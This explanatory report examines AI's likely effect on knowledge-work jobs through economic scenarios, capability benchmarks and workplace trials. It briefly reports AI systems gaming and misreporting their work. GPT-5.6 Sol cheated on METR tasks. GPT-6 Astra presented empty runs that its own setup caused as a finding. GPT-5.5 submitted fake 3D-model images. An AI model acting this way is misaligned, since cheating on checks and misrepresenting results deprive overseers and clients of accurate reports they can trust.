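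In the extreme scenario, roughly 22 million knowledge jobs disappear. On the broad definition, 51 million would have to disappear for most knowledge workers to lose their jobs. Even the extreme scenario has the economy growing by 15.4% in a single year, compared with a peak of 4.7% during the dot-com boom. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI and $44.44 trillion in this scenario. Anthropic thinks that reaching it would probably take AI systems that improve themselves, and some of the outside economists considered it more of a thought experiment than a scenario. Others thought that the modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data.

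In the extreme scenario, all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, but knowledge workers' total pay is 31% lower and other workers' is higher by nearly the same amount. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore knowledge workers' income.

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how fast pay adjusts, and economists have no agreed value for that. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds of pay adjustment, keeping AI's abilities and use the same. If pay adjusts at once, knowledge workers' pay ends up 42% below its level without AI, but their employment falls by only 1.3% and their unemployment rate is 2.6%. If pay makes only a tenth of the needed adjustment each year, they earn slightly more than they would have without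 AI, but their employment falls by 28.5% and their unemployment rate reaches 24%.

Current data do not show which scenario is under way. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market and small effects on productivity. That fits the modest scenario, but the other two also start from the mid-2026 data, and almost all of the difference between the three arises after 2027.

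### Acemoglu's much smaller number

The modest scenario resembles the best-known skeptical estimate, from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). The estimate uses Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's productivity gain is roughly a task's share of spending multiplied by the fall in its cost. If reviewing contracts accounts for 1% of spending and AI makes it 30% cheaper, the economy gains 0.3%. From existing estimates of exposure and cost savings, Acemoglu concluded that AI would affect just under 5% of tasks within ten years and make them about 14% cheaper on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity, meaning output from the same labor and capital, of no more than 0.66% over the decade.

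Korinek and colleagues use the same theorem, multiplying labor's 60% share of income by m, d and a. In the modest scenario, this gives a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.7%. That is almost exactly Acemoglu's figure, but reached by 2030 instead of the mid-2030s. The scenario's GDP gain is larger, at 1.6%, because firms also invest more. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. He argued that models remain far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs.

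The formula can give very different results depending on its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with a very different one that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached using the same formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It projects from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers that AI will raise productivity on affected tasks by an average of 175%, then multiplies that by 19.9% of tasks and a 57% labor share of costs to get an overall gain of about 20%. That is too high even on its own assumptions, because the formula needs the fall in cost. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done has cut the cost of each task by 64%, which gives a result of about 7%. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's allowance for tasks that AI could do but that firms would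 not find worth automating within ten years.

More forecasts are close to the modest scenario than the published comparison shows. Korinek and colleagues list a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, among those that resemble their substantial scenario. But the group's paper, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), projects that GDP will be only 1.5% higher by 2035 because of AI, about the gain that the modest scenario reaches by 2030.

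These productivity estimates don't forecast employment. The formula leaves out the automation share and the new-task ratio because a 30% cut in a task's cost adds the same amount to productivity whether a worker does the task faster or a machine does it alone. Two economies with the same productivity gains could therefore employ very different numbers of accountants.

### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also got inputs to the model from the public, through a Morning Consult poll of 10,980 US adults from August 11 to 23, 2026. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated how widely people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long someone whose job AI had taken would need to find work in a new occupation.

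The median respondent expected AI to be able to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. The other median answers were that AI would work alone about half the time, cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and leave displaced workers searching for work for about eight months. Running each respondent's answers through the model gives a median fall in knowledge employment of 4.2%, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% to a 9% fall, and Anthropic puts about 10% of all respondents in line with the extreme scenario.

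Respondents did not forecast employment, and only 3,259 of them answered all five questions about 2030 (others had a version about 2027). The way their answers are converted into the model's inputs is also debatable. Being able to do six of eight tasks counts as being able to do 71% of knowledge work, which treats a Nobel-level discovery and routine emails as equal shares of office work. When the survey asked knowledge workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that by 2030 AI would be able to do the work that takes up 27% of their hours. That is less than the 32% of knowledge work that AI can do in the modest scenario. The answers about their own jobs probably better reflect what people know, although people also tend to see their own jobs as harder to automate than everyone else's.

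### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make the results too mild. If laid-off workers spend less, shops and restaurants sell less and lay off people too, but the model leaves out this fall in consumer demand. It also has no advances in robotics, so construction, nursing support and other physical work can always absorb people who leave offices. The lack of robotics is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Anyone who changes groups immediately earns the new group's full wage, even if their old skills no longer count. AI speeds up research a little in the model, but the model leaves out the feedback by which better AI produces better AI, except as far as the user builds that into the inputs.

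The model assumes that all workers within a group are interchangeable, so a laid-off claims clerk can fill a vacancy for a software architect. Its figures for job switching therefore include only moves out of knowledge work. Many people might have to change occupations within knowledge work even if total knowledge employment barely changed.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. In the model, governments do not respond to rising unemployment, and building data centers creates no extra demand. By assumption, AI also never makes a task more expensive, which helps to explain why GDP rises in every scenario. Survey respondents who said that tasks take longer with AI count as having no gain, on the grounds that people could choose not to use it.

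The paper's publisher sells AI, and part of the data comes from its own product. It is hard to say which way that would bias the results, since the paper includes both a reassuring scenario and an alarming one and gives no probability for either. The labels "modest" and "extreme" still influence readers, who may assume the middle scenario is the likely one. The equations are public, so the safest way to use the paper is to ignore the labels and calculate what conditions would produce a given loss of jobs.

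### What would halve knowledge employment?

The paper models only three scenarios, but its equations 13 and 15 can also be solved in reverse to find how much automation would halve knowledge employment. The figures below are calculated from those equations and are not results that Korinek and colleagues report. They compare employment in 2024 with the long-run level that the economy would settle at once every displaced worker had found a job. The scenario table instead gives simulated changes since mid-2026, with people still between jobs.

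Let u be the share of knowledge work done with AI. The share of knowledge work that no longer needs people, L, is then

L = u × [1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−(1 − σ)a)]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With the extreme scenario's inputs, the bracket is 1 − 0 − 0.1 × 0.67, or 0.93. An automated instance releases all of its labor. An augmented one releases only a third, because the work gets cheaper and customers want more of it.

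Knowledge employment falls by less than L, because some of the people AI displaces stay in knowledge work. As the economy gets richer, demand rises for everything, including the knowledge work that still needs people. If knowledge workers make up 62.4% of the workforce, the fraction of knowledge jobs that remains is (1 − L)/(1 − 0.624L). Suppose AI removes half of the knowledge work (L = 0.5). Out of 100 workers' worth of work, 31.2 units of knowledge work and 37.6 units of other work remain. The same 100 people now share these 68.8 units, and about 45 of them do knowledge work, down from 62, so knowledge employment has fallen by 27%.

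L has to reach 73% to halve employment. With the same gain and automation share as the extreme scenario, and likewise no new tasks, AI would have to do or assist with about 78% of all knowledge work, compared with 48% in that scenario and about 2% in mid-2026. To remove 33 million jobs, AI would have to do or assist with about 60%. That would be half of the narrow group's jobs if every lost job were a desk job.

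| Fall in knowledge employment if the share of knowledge work done with AI is | 48% | 78% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario's a, ψ and ρ | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Substantial scenario's a, ψ and ρ | 14% | 26% | 37% |
| Extreme scenario's a, ψ and ρ | 23% | 50% | 84% |

With the substantial scenario's inputs, even using AI for every single piece of knowledge work would not halve employment.

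Changing one input at a time in the case where employment halves shows which inputs matter most. If people use AI for half as much work, employment falls by 18% instead of 50%. If one new task appears for every two that AI automates, it falls by 18.5%. If the automation share is 50% instead of 90%, it falls by 29%. But if AI makes each instance 1.35 times as productive instead of 2.2 times, employment still falls by 48%, because workers lose an automated task however little money the firm saves. Whether AI works unattended and whether new work appears therefore matter about as much as how much AI can do, and far more than how large the savings are.

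The result is especially sensitive to the new-task ratio. With the extreme scenario's gain and automation share, one new task for every four automated ones limits the fall in knowledge employment to 48%, just under half, even if AI does or assists with all knowledge work. That ratio is half the 1987–2017 one. Anyone who expects most knowledge jobs to disappear has to believe, as Amodei does, that AI will create new work for people far more slowly than earlier technologies did.

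For anyone who does believe that, stopping at 2030 is misleading, because if m and d kept following the extreme scenario's curves past the end of the simulation, AI would reach 78% of knowledge work in the second half of 2031.

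## Tests of how much office work AI can do

Researchers have two ways to measure how much office work AI can do. Some rate tasks by whether a language model could speed them up, without testing a model on them. Others give a model real assignments and have people in the trade judge the results. The ratings cover nearly every occupation but are weak evidence about whether AI could replace people. The tests on real work are better evidence, though their scores vary enormously with the kind of work and the judges' standard.

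### Rating tasks on paper

The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 each judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each task in the US government's catalog of occupations without making the result worse. A task counted as fully exposed if an ordinary chatbot would be enough, and as half exposed if someone would first have to build software around the model. On that scale, around 80% of American workers were in jobs where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and about 19% were in jobs where at least half were.

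A job's score depends heavily on how much the software tasks count. For example, a chatbot might be able to speed up three of a job's ten tasks, and special software four more. The job would score 30% if the software tasks count for nothing, 50% if they count half and 70% if they count in full.

In 2023, these scores were informed guesses. Nobody had the model do the tasks, much of the software did not exist yet, and the human raters knew language models well but had never worked in most of the occupations. The scores also don't reflect much of the progress since then. A task got the top score if a chatbot could halve the time it took in 2023, so its score is the same now that a newer model can do it alone.

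You can't tell from a high score whether a job will shrink. Suppose all of a worker's tasks take equally long. If AI halves the time for half of them, it saves a quarter of the working week, and if it does them outright, it saves half, but the score is the same in both cases. Even if we knew exactly how many hours AI saved, we would still need to know how much more customers would buy when the price fell, and whether the worker could usefully spend the spare hours on the rest of the job. High scores are best used to decide where to look for effects, as Massenkoff and McCrory did when they combined scores with records of what people use Claude for.

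### Giving AI whole assignments

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), comes much closer to actual office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and each ends in something a client or manager would receive, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. When the test came out in fall 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

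*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), published a month after GDPval, gives a far lower figure. The index, a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Chinese technology outlet Xin Zhiyuan (2026), in a report on the index's July 2026 update, says the projects came from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, covered 23 fields and took a professional a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

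At launch, the best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the testing. If the other 22 were counted as failures, its score would be 14.6%.

Better models account for only part of that sixfold rise. The newer agents also had a second AI that opened the files, checked them against the client's brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because it costs more for the same amount of text. The 240 projects were worth a little over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. A client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $930 per acceptable project, not counting the time needed to check which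 ones were acceptable. AI at this level would not yet be cheaper than the average freelancer, except on the kinds of projects where a client knows in advance that it does well.

The two tests give different results mainly because they contain different work. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index call for 3D models, building plans, animation or audio, which an agent has to make with specialist software. Most of what clerks and analysts produce is more like the documents in GDPval, so the Remote Labor Index probably understates how much of their work AI can do. GDPval overstates how much of a whole job AI can do, because its tasks come with a clear brief and the necessary files, and a finished document is only part of what an employer pays for.

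Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to include more of the context of office work by testing models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each got 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research report. They also got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would have. They had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch's researchers scored the results by the standards they apply to their colleagues.

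In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would still have rejected every delivery or sent it back for changes, so the score does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. They were good at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that called for taste. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

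Epoch repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI ability. Eleven tasks from one small research organization can't represent office work in general, and researchers may be stricter about their own work than an ordinary employer would be. The test also hides some of the progress, because Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them and the average then covers only the harder ones. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

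### Steady gains or sudden jumps

Workers would have little warning if AI went from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a year. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI improves in this way or more gradually across all tasks. The MIT team took tasks from the government catalog used for the exposure ratings, keeping those that involve text and on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote about 12,000 examples of some 6,600 tasks and had 41 models answer them. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means a manager could use the answer without editing it.

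Across all the models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers scored 7 or more. About half were as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success rates varied only moderately between fields, from 50% for legal tasks to 64% for office and administrative tasks and 69% for the text tasks of repair workers. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

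Longer tasks were only slightly harder for AI. A task that takes a person ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. Newer models improved on short and long tasks alike, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide. The length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but this result is easy to misread because a gain of only 6.6 points in the success rate makes that length ten times as long. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the failure rate, which has been halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

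If that continued, AI would complete most of these tasks at the minimum acceptable quality 88–97% of the time by 2030. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* summarized an earlier version of the study, which had some 17,000 evaluations and projected 80–95% by 2029, so more than tripling the data hardly changed the projection. The team regards its projection as an upper bound because the growth in computing power behind past progress may slow. But its data stop in 2025, before the release of the models that now lead the other tests.

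Each prompt also contained everything the model needed to know, the answer had to fit in 700 words, and no task involved opening files or talking to colleagues. The projection therefore covers only writing acceptable answers to well-posed questions, which is less than doing most of a job.

### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known evidence for faster change comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR paid skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. It then had AI agents attempt the same tasks and scored the results with a computer program. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. It isn't how long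 the model can work by itself, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

The horizon was about an hour when METR introduced the measure in March 2025. tdo (2025) posted METR's result for GPT-5 that summer in *tdko's Shortform*, and Cotra (2026) gives its results for two later Claude models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The most recent figure is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

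| Model | Results published | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

AI time horizons are clearly rising, but the recent estimates are rough. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks to test it on. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 if METR left those attempts out and more than 270 if cheating counted as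 success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't mean equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

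Success falls about four times as steeply with task length in METR's data as in the MIT data, a pattern closer to sudden jumps in ability than to gradual gains across all tasks. Mertens and colleagues concluded that neither very short tasks nor errors in the reported times were enough to explain the difference. They think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks have right answers that a program can check, while most office tasks do not. The Remote Labor Index is consistent with this, since the projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for AI there either. If this is correct, programmers may face sudden jumps in what AI can do, while managers and administrators see slower change across most of what they write.

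METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do any eight-hour job. The people who set the times had no background on the projects, so a fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would be faster. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does.

### Reliability

An employer who wants to stop checking a model's work needs far more than 50% success, and the length of task a model can do shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. GPT-5 could do tasks of up to 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but 25 minutes at 80%. In the MIT study, which covered models up to the third quarter of 2025, the longest tasks that the best models could do 80% of the time took people no more than about five minutes.

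An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or only sometimes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Consistent failures are easier to manage, because an employer can learn which tasks not to give the model. On the inconsistent third, the model may still fail a task it has done correctly before.

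Small error rates add up in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will get ten steps in a row right only 74% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Agents increasingly catch their own mistakes, as the checking loop in the Remote Labor Index shows, so the real figure may be higher.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor who used Anthropic's newest model before its release, argues that simple errors and invented facts are no longer its main weakness. He calls the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, but notes that most jobs involve much else. The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe and show up mostly in the parts of a job that tests leave out.

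### What the tests leave out

Almost every test gives the model a task that somebody has already chosen and described. In a real job, a good part of the work is deciding what to do, and there is least evidence that AI can do this part. METR addressed this in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. One of them was to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

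Hong and colleagues saw the same weakness in Epoch's test. The models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra left the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs came back empty. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models, although its own setup had caused them.

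A plausible reason for the lag is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check them. Nobody can quickly score the choice of a research direction or a marketing plan. Newer models are improving faster on checkable work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, tested in September, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Much office work falls between the two kinds. A reconciled account is easy to check, while the quality of advice to a client may take years to become clear.

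Newer models do seem to be getting better at work that depends on unwritten context. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, knows which supplier always invoices late and which manager wants a phone call before a bill goes out. The MIT prompts and METR's tasks deliberately left out this kind of knowledge to be fair to people and models alike. ORGWorld, a newer test, puts some of it back, along with some of the coordination that office work requires. Agents work through simulated nine-hour days in which their duties change and they must follow the organization's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models finished fewer than 20%. The gap between the top model and most of the others suggests that the ability is recent. Real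 colleagues forget to reply or disagree about what they asked for, so simulated ones are presumably easier to deal with.

Models are also getting better at operating ordinary software. They used to be unable to do many clerical tasks because they were poor at this. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

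None of these tests measures liability. If an accountant signs a tax return with a serious error, the client can sue and the accountant may lose their license. An AI model has no license, so a firm that removes the accountant must bear all the risk or find an insurer who will. Better models make fewer mistakes, which lowers the cost of bearing the risk, but only courts, regulators and insurers can settle who bears it. Setting up the system also costs money. Krass cites MIT research on AI that interprets images, which found that the tasks worth automating at current costs account for less than 4% of US pay.

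The time spent checking AI's work can cancel the gains from a mediocre model, but it protects workers much less against a good one. An analyst might take seven hours to write a report and one hour to check a draft. Suppose AI drafts every report, and the analyst checks each draft and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. If 16% of the drafts are acceptable, the average report takes 6.9 hours, so AI saves almost no time. At 70%, it takes 3.1 hours, and at 90%, 1.7 hours. One analyst can then produce four times as many reports as before, and unless clients want four times as many, the firm needs fewer analysts even though a person still checks every page.

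The result changes if the analyst has to trace every figure back to its source and checking takes three hours. AI then wastes time if fewer than 43% of its drafts are acceptable, and even at 90% a report takes 3.7 hours on average. Using another model as the checker would save much of that time, but it does not work well yet. When the Center for AI Safety tried automatic judges on the freelance projects, the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and the only way to notice was to open the 3D model and look at its geometry.

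## Experiments that gave AI to some workers and not others

The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves in a real job is to give it to some workers but not to similar ones, and compare how much each group gets done.

### Why chance should decide who gets the AI

Workers who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. When Microsoft introduced a new AI coding tool in early 2026, engineers who had been submitting at least two code changes a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than engineers who had submitted none (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*). Simply comparing the output of users and non-users would have mistaken this existing difference for an effect of the tool. If a lottery decides who gets the tool, the groups differ only by chance before the tool is introduced, and in a large sample those differences are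 usually small.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows why random assignment matters. Social scientists who had already chosen to use AI coding agents produced more research than those who had not. But when Anthropic gave its own agent, Claude Code, to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted one, they started 14% more projects than the control group over six months but submitted or posted no more papers. More papers could still follow, since six months is a short time to finish one. The trial also tested a fairly small difference in AI use, because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For example, 28% of them used it to check the robustness of their results, compared with 39% of those given Claude Code.

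When a company won't assign an AI tool at random, researchers often study a staggered rollout, comparing teams that already have the tool with teams still waiting for it. The comparison works only if the order in which teams get the tool is unrelated to how their work was already going.

### Customer support with a chat assistant

In fall 2020, two years before ChatGPT, a large company began the best-known staggered rollout, gradually giving its customer-support staff an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The assistant suggested replies, which staff could ignore. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 of these workers and found that the assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. At that rate, the same number of issues takes 13% fewer hours.

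Most of the gain went to beginners. An early version of the paper put the gain at 34% for new and low-skilled workers, while the most experienced became slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where a chat assistant sped up weaker workers and disrupted the routines of the best ones.

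The GPT-3 study is too old to show how much AI can now do in customer support, but it also found that workers with the assistant were less likely to quit. A firm that loses fewer people needs to hire fewer replacements, even if it cuts no positions.

### Software developers

In the earliest trial with developers, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a small web server 55.8% faster than those without it. Effects on ordinary work were smaller. Three trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found a combined 26% increase in completed tasks, according to the review *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). Less experienced developers again gained the most. These trials tested early assistants, which mostly completed code that a person had started.

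In METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial had 16 developers work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them 20–24% faster.

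METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

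*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found a 12% speedup on the tasks that developers had expected AI to help with most, compared with 6% overall. These speedups are modest, but the reanalysis could not include tasks that developers never submitted. The slowdown measured with early 2025 tools was real, but it is no longer good evidence about current tools.

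Most of the evidence on coding agents from 2026 comes from rollouts that did not assign the tools at random. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's rival agent, Copilot CLI, in January 2026 with colleagues who used neither. The adopters merged about 24% more pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for approval, than predicted from their earlier record and their colleagues' activity. The gain lasted through the four months of data and was on top of any gain from the other AI tools that Microsoft's engineers already had.

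However, the adopters volunteered, so they may already have been pulling ahead. The researchers tested for this by pretending that the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely. The number of pull requests also rises if people merely split their work into smaller pieces, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

More code does not always mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates, using data up to March 2026.

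| Change after a firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not statistically clear) | +30% |
| Saved code changes | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not statistically clear) | +23% |
| Finished work items | No clear change | No clear change; a rise of more than 12% ruled out |
| All employees | No clear change | About zero; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |
| Engineers | No clear change | About zero; a fall of more than 13.8% ruled out |

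Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code written and work finished to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even wider gap by matching users and non-users among more than 100,000 developers. Saved code changes rose by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones, but software releases rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces the number of new apps grew moderately, while total usage did not grow. Flat usage is evidence against the hope that people will use much more software once it gets cheaper, but only mild evidence, because a lot of business software never reaches an app store and customers may need longer to find new uses.

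### Email, documents and meetings

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized trial of a general office assistant. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave about half of 7,137 participating workers six months of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, meeting and document programs.

Before the trial, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Those who got Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours on average. The median worker with a license used Copilot in only 39% of the weeks, and workers who used it in more than half of the weeks cut their email time by 3.6 hours a week. Workers with Copilot answered about as many email threads as before, spent about as much time in meetings, and did not complete significantly more documents.

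Dillon and colleagues think the main reason is coordination. A worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but shorter meetings require colleagues to agree, and the typical participant had only one close coworker with a license. In their companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), they add that better meeting summaries may lead workers to move more work into meetings.

Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and which firm people worked for predicted their use better than anything else measured, including their earlier work habits. These results are for the first release of Copilot, which summarized a thread or drafted a reply on request. An agent that works through an inbox on its own could save far more email time, but that alone would not solve the coordination problem.

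### Agents that carry out a whole task

A few experiments have tested AI that does a task from start to finish. Alibaba ran one in August 2024 on its shopping site Taobao, with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. A lottery assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard requests and to handle all other chats themselves.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that chats became shorter and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. Ratings fell substantially for the chats the AI agent could handle. Human supervisors did well when they took over a problem that was too hard for the agent, but badly when the system called them in because a customer was already angry. In those cases they sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. They also gave more attention to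 their other chats, so overall quality hardly changed.

The agent was eligible for under 10% of chats, which is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could handle. The trouble with angry customers may outlast that limit, because it depends on when a person steps in as well as on how good the AI is. Nobody can measure the longer-term effects from this trial, because it lasted 17 days and Alibaba gave the agent to every worker the day after it ended.

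Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. In the 2025 version of the paper, they were also 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days, so the extra offers do not seem to have gone to unsuitable people.

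Recruiters still had to review the interviews, and reviewing an AI-led one took them about twice as long as reviewing a human-led one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Suppose a human interview takes 20 minutes and the review five. Handing the interview to AI then cuts the recruiter's time from 25 minutes to ten, a 60% saving. That is far more than any AI assistant saved in ordinary work, because the recruiter no longer does most of the task.

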